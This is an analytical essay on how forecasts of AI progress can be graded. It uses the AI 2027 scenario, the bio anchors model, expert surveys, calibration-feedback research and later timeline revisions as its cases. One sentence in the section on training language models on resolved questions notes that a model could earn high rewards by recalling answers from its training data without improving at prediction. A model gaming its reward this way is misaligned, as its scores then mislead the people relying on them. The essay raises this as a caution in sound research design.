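All these dates depend on the ratio between the real pace and the scenario's pace staying constant, which the AI Futures Project didn't expect. It thought growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers would slow, and when it allowed for this in its forecasting model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the model left out AI's help in designing better chips, which would make the takeoff faster.

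More basically, the ratio might change because the early grades cover a period when people did nearly all the research, while the end of the scenario depends on AI doing it. Suppose the last stretch requires 60 months of research at human speed, and the scenario has AI making research five times as fast, so that it takes 12 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take about 18 months. But if AI makes research only 2.5 times as fast, and everything else still runs at 65%, it would take about 37 months. Grades for 2025 provide little evidence about which of these will happen, because AI was not yet speeding up research by much.

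A single ratio also hides differences between the parts of a scenario. By November the group thought AI's speedup of AI development, which matters most for the ending, had moved ahead of schedule. Anyone who projected the takeoff from February's average would have been assuming that this speedup would stay as far behind schedule as the rest of the scenario.

The forecasters gave the projection limited weight. In February Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, later than the start of the adjusted takeoff, but he expected the takeoff to last about one year instead of two. Lifland's median for coding automation was in the early 2030s. In August Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier by only one month to account for the 75% pace.

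By then the projection agreed closely with three other methods, which extrapolated time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent estimates would be, because the same people chose the parameters and the pace is itself partly a measure of time horizons, uplift and revenue.

The method is most useful for the near future, while the forces driving progress remain roughly the same. Even for such near-term forecasts, the group warned in February that it would probably be too early at the end of 2026 to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

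### Grading the parts of a model

Some forecasts of distant dates come from a model whose inputs can be checked every year. The best-known example is researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in Astral Codex Ten, found that most of the report's inputs had held up well but that one large error had made its forecast date badly wrong.

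Cotra's model estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to train AGI. She used several biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, to estimate how much computing power the training would need, and took a weighted average of the results. She then estimated how fast effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would grow, and projected that it would reach the required amount in the 2050s.

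In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI, and Alexander used Crox's figures. The first assumed rate below follows from the other two.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for a training run | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
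| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product of the two) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. They left out the growing length of training runs, which explains some of the gap in the first row. They expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

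An error in a growth rate compounds. Alexander puts the distance the model has to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². At a steady growth rate of g times a year, the time needed is

12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

At growth of 3.6 times a year, that takes 21.6 years, so counting from 2020 the date is about 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years and the date is about 2032. Correcting only the efficiency of algorithms gives growth of 8.3 times a year and a date of about 2033, so this one input accounts for more than eight of the ten years between the two dates. The full models are more complicated, but when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, its date moved by a similar amount, from 2043 to 2030.

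Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved about every 16 months, which is an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for AGI, partly because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody had built yet. Her estimate of 30% a year corresponds to halving about every 32 months. The measured rate for recent AI corresponds to halving about every eight months.

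So she adjusted her source's figure in the wrong direction, but that figure was also too low. With the unadjusted 68%, the calculation above gives 2038. Alexander explains the rest by later research, which found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because researchers have already made the obvious improvements on easy tasks. Matching a 2012 system was an easy task by the standards of frontier AI.

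Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other, but her report still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who correctly guessed in a later analysis that algorithms would improve faster, criticised the model for using fixed values instead of ranges for its main inputs. A range would have helped only if it was wide enough to include the measured rate, which fell outside the halving times of 13 to 36 months in the older evidence Cotra cited.

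Grading the inputs to a forecast for the 2050s can show within a few years that the forecast has gone wrong, and which part to fix. It can also show that a forecast looks right only because two errors cancel out, such as when algorithms improve faster than expected but spending grows more slowly.

But nobody can yet grade the model's figure for how much computation AGI requires, the input that gives the model its name. Alexander reports that the estimate barely changes if he keeps only the comparison he finds most plausible, a human brain planning over hours to days. This stability doesn't show that the estimate is correct. If AGI requires a thousand times more computation, the date moves later by about three years with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, and by more than five if growth falls back to 3.6-fold.

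Alexander also notes that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this only compares it with other forecasts, including the scenario he helped write. The corrected model deserves more trust than the original because its growth rates come from better data, but its date has not yet been graded.

### Trusting people who were right before

Another approach is to ignore the models and follow whoever has forecast best so far. In the 2022 tournament, however, the most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-range future that others could adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-term views were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

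This result shows that choosing the most accurate participants wouldn't have settled the argument between the optimists and the pessimists. It doesn't show that skill at short-range forecasting is useless for longer ranges. Nobody knows what will happen by 2100, so the institute could compare people's short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs, but couldn't check whether those beliefs were right.

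The tournament could also have missed a modest correlation between forecasting skill and long-term views. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose the true correlation between skill and a long-term view is 0.3, and luck reduces the correlation between skill and scores on the 38 questions to 0.5. If the luck is unrelated to the view, the expected correlation between scores and the view is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which the researchers would have had only about an even chance of detecting. Many of the questions were also about subjects such as hydrogen and carbon capture, where accuracy is weak evidence of someone's judgement about AI.

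A simpler reason why short-range grades don't settle the dispute over AI timelines may be that the people who disagree expect much the same thing in the short run. That would fit the similar accuracy of AI Digest respondents with short and long timelines. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for AGI, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. It identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

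If Lifland and Erdil both predict a score of 80% and the score is 80%, both deserve credit, but the result gives no reason to trust one over the other. A useful test would need a question on which they differ, such as how much of a company's research will be done without supervision by an AI that reaches that score.

The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then check whether the people who were most accurate over three years were also most accurate over eight, which is a more direct test than comparing their scores with the risks they forecast for 2100.

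### Researchers' dates keep moving

Surveys that repeat the same question offer another kind of early evidence. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the same milestone the AI Digest survey used. The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest results.

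| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The passage of time alone would have moved these dates in the other direction. A forecaster's median can move a few years later just because the milestone hasn't happened yet. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the 2023 respondents gave the milestone a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without it, 90% of the original probability remains. Half of that is 45%, so the new median is the year in which the original forecast reached 55%, which is later than 2047.

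The researchers' dates moved earlier instead, so the later respondents presumably thought AI had progressed faster than their predecessors expected. This suggests the 2016 and 2022 dates were too late, but the evidence is only a later forecast, and the milestone could still arrive in 2061.

The surveys also questioned different people, which may explain some of the movement. In the latest round, 10% of those invited replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI, which could bias the results in the opposite direction.

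The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement. The two-year change between 2016 and 2022 could easily be noise, but the 12-year change that followed is harder to dismiss as noise.

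The definition of the milestone matters even more. In December 2024, the researchers' forecast was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for automating every occupation. The two forecasts were also decades apart in 2023, and in 2022 the date for automating every occupation was 2164. If both milestones arrived in the 2040s, a grader could judge the same researchers almost exactly right or half a century too late, depending on which forecast was graded.

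AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, and some of those dates are close enough to grade. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that processes payments, and to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose). Today's coding agents can probably do both, but a strict grade would need a test for each. One reader who took only a quick look at the 2022 results complained that within months ChatGPT reached several milestones that researchers had put about five years away. The same reader noted that other forecasts seemed reasonable.

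Grading only the milestones that have already arrived would create the same bias as in LEAP's early results. Suppose a group's median forecast is 2028 for each of ten milestones, and three arrive by 2026. Those three can be marked as early, but no milestone can be marked as late until 2028 has passed. A fairer grade would cover all ten and use the probability respondents gave to each one arriving by 2026.

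On the mathematics question, according to Todd, the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a solution to one of them. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions. OpenAI says its system proved that they don't, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time. Such a proof would meet one of the official criteria for settling the problem.

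OpenAI has published the argument both as a paper and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run this check. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the official problem. When the paper came out, TechSpot reported that outside mathematicians would review it. Quanta treats the problem as solved, but according to Todd, nobody had formally validated the result as of 24 October. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

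Even if the proof holds, researchers whose median was 2054 could still have given a solution in 2026 a small chance. If a forecaster gives the event the same chance every year, a median 30 years away implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months, and a median ten years away implies about 11%. The early solution would therefore favour the ten-year forecast by less than three to one, even though the medians are 20 years apart. The respondents' original answers, with their three pairs of years and probabilities, would allow a better estimate of how surprised they should be.

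## Does feedback make forecasters more accurate in other fields?

Feedback can make forecasters more accurate, mainly by correcting how confident they are. In laboratory experiments, people who learned how well calibrated they had been usually gave better probabilities afterwards, sometimes after a single round. There is less evidence that feedback helps people tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a large tournament on world politics, every forecaster could see their own score, so nobody can tell how much the scores helped. Short training courses and teamwork improved accuracy there, but neither depends on learning the outcomes of earlier forecasts.

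### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters answer nearly the same question every day and usually learn the answer by the next day. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities.

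Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) point out in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are well calibrated too, and that all three groups get clear, repeated feedback. This fits the idea that feedback teaches calibration but doesn't prove it. Bettors who misjudge the odds may lose their money and stop, which would leave a well-calibrated group even if nobody had learned anything.

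Long-run improvement is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Local forecasts of rain and temperature in the United States got better between 1966 and 1986, but so did the weather service's centrally produced guidance. Better data and models could account for much of the local forecasters' progress.

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, and Harald Daan tested feedback more directly in a field experiment at Zierikzee, in the Netherlands. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) compares the experiment's first and second years. The forecasters received feedback between the two years, and it appeared to improve their forecasts. But by the second year they also had a year's practice at stating probabilities, and the weather may have been easier to predict. Separating these explanations would take a second group that forecast the same weather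 in both years without feedback.

Practice with quick feedback doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. *Weather Forecasting as a Learning Tool in a Large Service Course* (2013) found that university students' skill levelled off after an early period of practice, as it had among meteorology majors in an earlier study. The students did slightly better than a persistence forecast, which assumes conditions will stay the same, on the quantities traditionally used in forecasting contests. They didn't beat it on more complex ones, such as the moisture content of the air. Offering prizes halfway through a semester had mixed effects at best.

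### What people learn from a calibration report

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control the questions and the feedback. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with comprehensive feedback after each one. The participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

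Such fast learning suggests that people were making a simple correction to the numbers they stated. Suppose someone says 90% whenever she feels nearly sure, and she is right 75% of the time. Her average Brier score on those answers is 0.21. If she learns to say 75% in those cases instead, her score falls to 0.1875, an 11% improvement, even though she knows no more about the subject.

A correction like this may not suit other questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. AI forecasts could have the same problem. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' intervals were too narrow for revenue but wider than necessary for three of the benchmarks, so advice to widen them all would have improved the revenue intervals and made those three worse.

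### Outcomes alone, or a report on accuracy?

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with performance feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Some learned only the outcomes, while others received feedback on their calibration, on their ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, or on how closely their probabilities varied with the outcomes. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced overforecasting, which is giving events probabilities that are too high.

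Outcome feedback can also help, and its presentation matters. In an experiment on stock prices, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) gave one group only the outcomes and another group the outcomes in the same format as the forecasts. A third group received an overall accuracy score and detailed information about its calibration. All three became better calibrated, but forecasting skill improved only in the second and third groups. Forecasters who see only a price have to work out how it compares with the probabilities they gave. If the forecast divided possible price changes into ranges, for example, marking the range that came true would make the comparison easier.

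Other experiments also found that feedback reduced overconfidence. Stone and Opel (2000) found this for performance feedback in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, participants gave ranges for the next values of various data series. Their ranges were too narrow at first but improved significantly after feedback, even though the later series were new to them.

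Feedback after every forecast can backfire, because each outcome is partly luck. When people forecast inflation, outcome feedback after each judgement reduced overforecasting but made their forecasts more erratic, which cancelled the benefit.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a monthly figure varies at random around a fixed average, with variance σ². Someone who always predicts the average has an expected squared error of σ². Someone who always predicts last month's figure has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the random variation in both months adds to the error. Someone who moves their prediction only a tenth of the way towards each new figure has a long-run expected squared error of about 1.05σ². But if the average can shift, someone who adjusts this slowly will be late to notice, and one surprising month isn't enough to tell a shift from random variation.

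Feedback can also teach people to adjust a good baseline forecast less. In 2007, a group of experts who adjusted a statistical model's forecasts by hand had a training session with feedback. Over the next three months, they departed less from the model's forecasts and their accuracy improved substantially. Those months could have been easier to forecast, which may explain some of the improvement, but the change in the experts' behaviour suggests that many of their earlier adjustments had made the forecasts worse.

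### Training, teams and selection in a political tournament

The experiment closest to AI forecasting in time scale was a tournament on world politics. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began it in 2011. Mellers and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, one of five competing university teams. Its forecasters received 199 questions in the first two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed.

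In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to different kinds of training and teamwork. Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend past trends where appropriate and watch for overconfidence. Some people then worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and others discussed the questions in teams of up to 25. A separate group traded in prediction markets.

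The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period each question was open. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% to a yes/no question scores 0.5.

| Group | Brier score | Improvement on untrained people working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 | – |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 8% |
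| Team, untrained | 0.32 | 18% |
| Team, trained | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.19 | 51% |

People chose which questions to answer, which could distort these raw averages. But training and teamwork also improved accuracy when Mellers and colleagues compared people's scores within each question.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of feedback, because everyone, including people with no training or team, could see their own Brier score and the leading scores in their group. Training gave people rules before they had made a forecast, and teammates could correct each other before anyone knew the outcome. Mellers and colleagues suggest that their forecasters benefited from clear scores and long practice, which is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without scores.

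The superforecasters' large advantage began with selection. Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best performers from the first year, about the top 2%, in five elite teams. If first-year scores had been half skill and half luck, a group selected this way would have been about 2.4 standard deviations better than average that year. Its expected advantage in the second year would still be about 1.2 standard deviations, even if its members had learned nothing. Some decline is normal because there is no way to exclude people who were only lucky.

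The expected decline didn't happen. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same result two years in a row. The superforecasters may have had more skill and less luck than in the example, but their circumstances had also changed. They worked with other top performers and made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. The project moved all of its top performers into elite teams, so it couldn't compare them with similar people working alone to measure how much the teams contributed.

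Scores can be useful even if forecasters learn nothing from them. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the participants and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over the two years. An organisation could therefore use last year's scores to decide whose forecasts to follow this year. This would improve its forecasts even if no individual forecaster got better.

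### Did a year of scores help?

Training that never took more than an hour improved the Brier scores of people working alone by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the tournament's four successive years.

A year's experience had no such clear effect. Returning forecasters had already made predictions for months and seen their scores, but they weren't significantly more accurate than newcomers who answered questions in the same year. This discouraging result is probably the tournament's best evidence about whether forecasters learn from their scores.

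It isn't a clean test, though, because people chose whether to return and the project had moved the best performers into elite teams. Removing the top 2% would lower the remaining group's average by only about 0.05 standard deviations, too little to hide a large benefit from experience, but a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Concentrated effort was more promising than experience alone. In the first three years, people who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate. Some of that advantage comes from revising forecasts after more news has come out. Mellers and colleagues found that early forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the final fifth of a question's life. They attribute these errors to a failure to update.

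In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to mark which principles they had used when explaining a forecast. Those who compared the question with similar past events tended to be more accurate, while those who mentioned a post-mortem, a review of what had gone wrong earlier, tended to be less accurate. People mostly carry out post-mortems after bad forecasts, so this doesn't mean that post-mortems make forecasters less accurate. Testing their effect would require assigning some forecasters to review their errors and others not to.

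Forecasters can learn the wrong lesson from a single outcome. For example, one of the tournament's questions asked in September 2011 whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the question resolved Yes.

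Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would produce those scores. A forecaster who learned only from this outcome might decide to ignore base rates and distrust teammates, although both training and teamwork helped across all the questions.

### Training language models on resolved questions

Language models can receive far more feedback than people. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates an average of 2,047 prediction questions a day, about ten times as many as the Good Judgment Project asked in two years. An AI agent answers them, and the system records how it reached each answer. When the outcome is known, the system matches it to that record and calculates a reward. It then updates the agent using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour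 more likely.

*FutureWorld* reports that this training can improve prediction over time. Each reward comes from an outcome, as did the feedback that made people's inflation forecasts more erratic. But training can average over thousands of cases before it changes the model much, which greatly reduces the effect of luck in any one case.

The reward should also use a proper score, such as the Brier score. If it used absolute error, the model would learn to exaggerate, as people would.

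Researchers can also start with identical copies of a model, which is impossible with people. They could train one copy on real outcomes and another on the same questions with the outcomes shuffled, then test both on later events. Both copies could learn how often the answer is Yes, but only the first could learn which kinds of question tend to get a Yes. If the first copy did better on the later questions, the likely reason would be the information in the real outcomes. A third copy without this training would show whether the later questions had become easier.

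Using live questions also means the answers aren't available during training. If researchers train a model on old questions, the answers may already be in its original training data or in search results. The model could then get high rewards for repeating them without becoming better at prediction.

But live training can only use outcomes as they occur. A model that began on 1 January and received 2,047 outcomes a day would have about 750,000 by the end of the year, and none would be for a forecast made more than a year ahead. It is also unclear whether practice on questions that resolve quickly improves forecasts of AI progress. The training Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people carried over to only some of the other tasks, which is a reason for caution, though a model may not learn in the same way.

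### Tomorrow's rain and next year's benchmark score

Feedback helps forecasters most when outcomes arrive quickly, there are many similar cases, and nobody disputes what happened. Rain forecasts meet all three conditions, but annual benchmark forecasts largely don't.

| Condition | Tomorrow's rain | Next year's benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the outcome | About a day | About a year |
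| Outcomes per year | Up to 365 at one place | Perhaps a few dozen, many of them closely related |
| Similarity between cases | The same physical processes, with seasons that repeat | New models, new training methods and sometimes new tests |
| Clarity of the outcome | A rain gauge can decide | Depends on the version, the tester and the software around the model |

Slow outcomes hinder calibration less than one might expect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made most of their improvement after a single round of feedback, which covered 200 judgements. In principle, someone forecasting AI progress could learn a lot from one annual report if it covered enough independent questions.

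The number of questions is harder to fix. Suppose that events a forecaster gives an 80% chance really happen 65% of the time. Over ten such forecasts, luck typically moves the observed rate by about 15 percentage points, as much as the forecaster's overconfidence. Over 40, luck moves it by only about 7.5 points, and the overconfidence begins to become noticeable.

A weather forecaster who says 80% on one day in ten makes 40 such forecasts in a little over a year. Someone who answers 20 AI questions every January and gives 80% to two of them takes 20 years to make as many.

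Asking more AI questions would shorten the wait only to a limited extent, because forecasting errors within a year are correlated. At the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, each year provides the equivalent of at most about 3.3 independent questions, so collecting the equivalent of 40 would take at least 12 years. Rain forecasters get many nearly independent cases a year because, although rainy days come in runs, today's weather is little help in predicting the weather two months from now.

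Revising a forecast every month doesn't give a forecaster more outcomes to learn from, because twelve estimates of the best score on 31 December are all graded against the same result. Asking a separate question about the best score at the end of each month would provide faster feedback, but mostly about short-range forecasting. A person could learn to predict next month's score very well by staying close to the current one, but that habit would fail over a year in which scores rose by 40 points.

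A correct lesson can go out of date when the field changes. Suppose a forecaster underestimates benchmark scores for two years and learns to add ten points to every estimate. If progress then slows, or the test approaches its maximum score, the correction introduces a new error. A weather forecaster's corrections can also become outdated, for example when a new computer model replaces the one they were meant to correct, but the forecaster sees outcomes daily and can discover this in weeks.

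People who forecast AI progress can use the methods that helped in the political tournament before they get any feedback. They can discuss their reasons with others, update their forecasts when news arrives and start from how fast scores on similar benchmarks have risen. Choosing the similar benchmarks takes judgement, and there are far fewer of them than there are past rainy days for weather forecasters to use.

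## Have AI forecasters improved after being graded?

Some AI forecasters have done better after being graded, while others have corrected one error but made another. Nobody has yet shown that grading caused an improvement, because the forecasters also had newer data, tried harder or faced different questions the second time.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, has one of the longest records in AI forecasting. In August 2021 his research group paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, though the average participant stood to earn only about $20 per question.

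| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU outcomes both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Nearly all of the error on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. The result came out on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, and anyone learning from the grade would have come to expect slower progress.

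Steinhardt had no score of his own for that year, but he would probably have done worse than the forecasters. He had written in 2021 that he expected MATH to remain hard, and he was surprised that they thought AI would pass 50% by 2025.

In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (July 2022), Steinhardt explains how he made his next forecasts. He and his research group spent an hour listing possible sources of improvement, looking up data and revising their first guesses after a discussion. Adding up the likely improvements gave a MATH score of 71%, and so did extending the past trend at 60% of its earlier speed. He noted that he had underestimated progress before and might need to forecast higher. Metaculus forecasters were at 74%, and he settled on 73%.

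| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, as of July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Past trend at full speed | 85.1% | 89% |
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the two outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. Both were well within the range he expected, although he acknowledges that two forecasts are a very small sample.

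The Hypermind forecasters had the same results to learn from. Their error on MATH fell from 38 points to about 6, but their error on MMLU rose from 10 points to 14, and the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. So a clear and recent failure wasn't enough to fix their MMLU forecast. Some of them may never have looked at it again; one participant wondered whether the Hypermind figures included old forecasts that nobody had updated.

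Steinhardt thought effort explained part of the difference between good and bad forecasts. In 2022 he judged AI experts by what they said in hallway conversations. A year later he judged them by formal predictions, which carried a small reward for accuracy, and they did much better. If the first grading helped Steinhardt mainly by persuading him to spend an hour on the problem, he could have had that benefit without a grade.

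Forecasters can also treat another group's grade as a warning. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Even so, the institute found that AI scored much higher on MATH and MMLU than participants had expected.

Metaculus forecasters made the opposite error on MATH in the short run. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives their final median for June 2023 as 76.3%. The middle half of their distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and even the low end of that range was just above the outcome. But in July 2022 their median for June 2025 was 88%, and AI had reached 94.8% by 1 January 2025, according to the resolution of Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. A forecaster who had learned only to raise every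 estimate would have done worse on the first question and better on the second.

Steinhardt also graded his reasons, which few forecasters do. He had listed how much each kind of improvement might add to the MATH score, so he could compare the list with what happened. He attributed the gain of roughly 18 points mostly to a larger, better-trained model and to training it on worked solutions. He had expected most of these changes but forgotten that new models also learn from more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. These lessons are more useful than "aim higher" because he can add them to his next list.

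### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often than anyone else discussed here. The revisions are easy to misread because they concern different milestones: an AI that can replace a company's programmers (Automated Coder), one that can replace its researchers (Superhuman AI Researcher), and AGI.

| Revision | Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
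|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 |

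None of these milestones has arrived, so nobody can say which median was best, but we can check what prompted each change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April revision mainly to new measurements. METR had changed its tasks and tested new models, and the results suggested that time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so he also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

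By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. If the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is about 12 doublings away. Reaching it takes five and a half years at 5.5 months per doubling, or four years at 4 months. Lowering the requirement to one year as well cuts the wait to three and a half years, so the doubling time accounts for three-quarters of the reduction. The group's model gives earlier dates because it allows for faster growth later, but the comparison suggests that most of the April revision would have happened without any grading.

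The grade of *AI 2027* appears further down Kokotajlo and colleagues' list, in support of a revision they had other reasons to make.

### Was the lengthening in 2025 a mistake?

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo's original AGI median of 2028 will probably look more accurate than his revised median of December 2030. The revision would then have made his forecast less accurate, but it could still have been a sensible reading of the evidence.

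In 2025 the evidence pointed to slower progress. Benchmark scores fell short of the scenario, and METR's trial with programmers suggested that AI had been helping less than the group thought. A median forecast of 2028, made in April 2025, implies a wait of 33 to 44 months, depending on the month in 2028. At the 65% pace, that wait would end between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's new median was at the late end of that range, so he lengthened his forecast by about as much as the evidence justified.

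Changing direction twice isn't a sign of error either. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, since they could otherwise make it at once. For a probability p, today's value should equal the average of the values the forecaster expects to hold tomorrow:

p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)].

Revisions that nearly always go the same way suggest that the forecaster is slow to respond to evidence. The group's last three revisions all moved to earlier dates, but the August one was tiny, and three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely.

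In 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026, before anyone knew the outcome, he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate. He planned to set his dates later than the model's again, though by less. In November he moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is at least as hard to build, from about 2030 to 2027. If the November forecast is right, he was wrong to conclude in August that the model's date was too early.

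Lifland had learned more from an actual outcome. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he wrote that his median had moved earlier, to about 2050, partly because the MATH result had forced him to adjust his intuitions. That was closer to the dates he gives now but still about two decades later, so one large miss on a benchmark corrected only part of whatever was making his forecasts late.

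### Did the November revision come too late?

The November revision followed METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. To use that estimate, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI-driven acceleration had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date of a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

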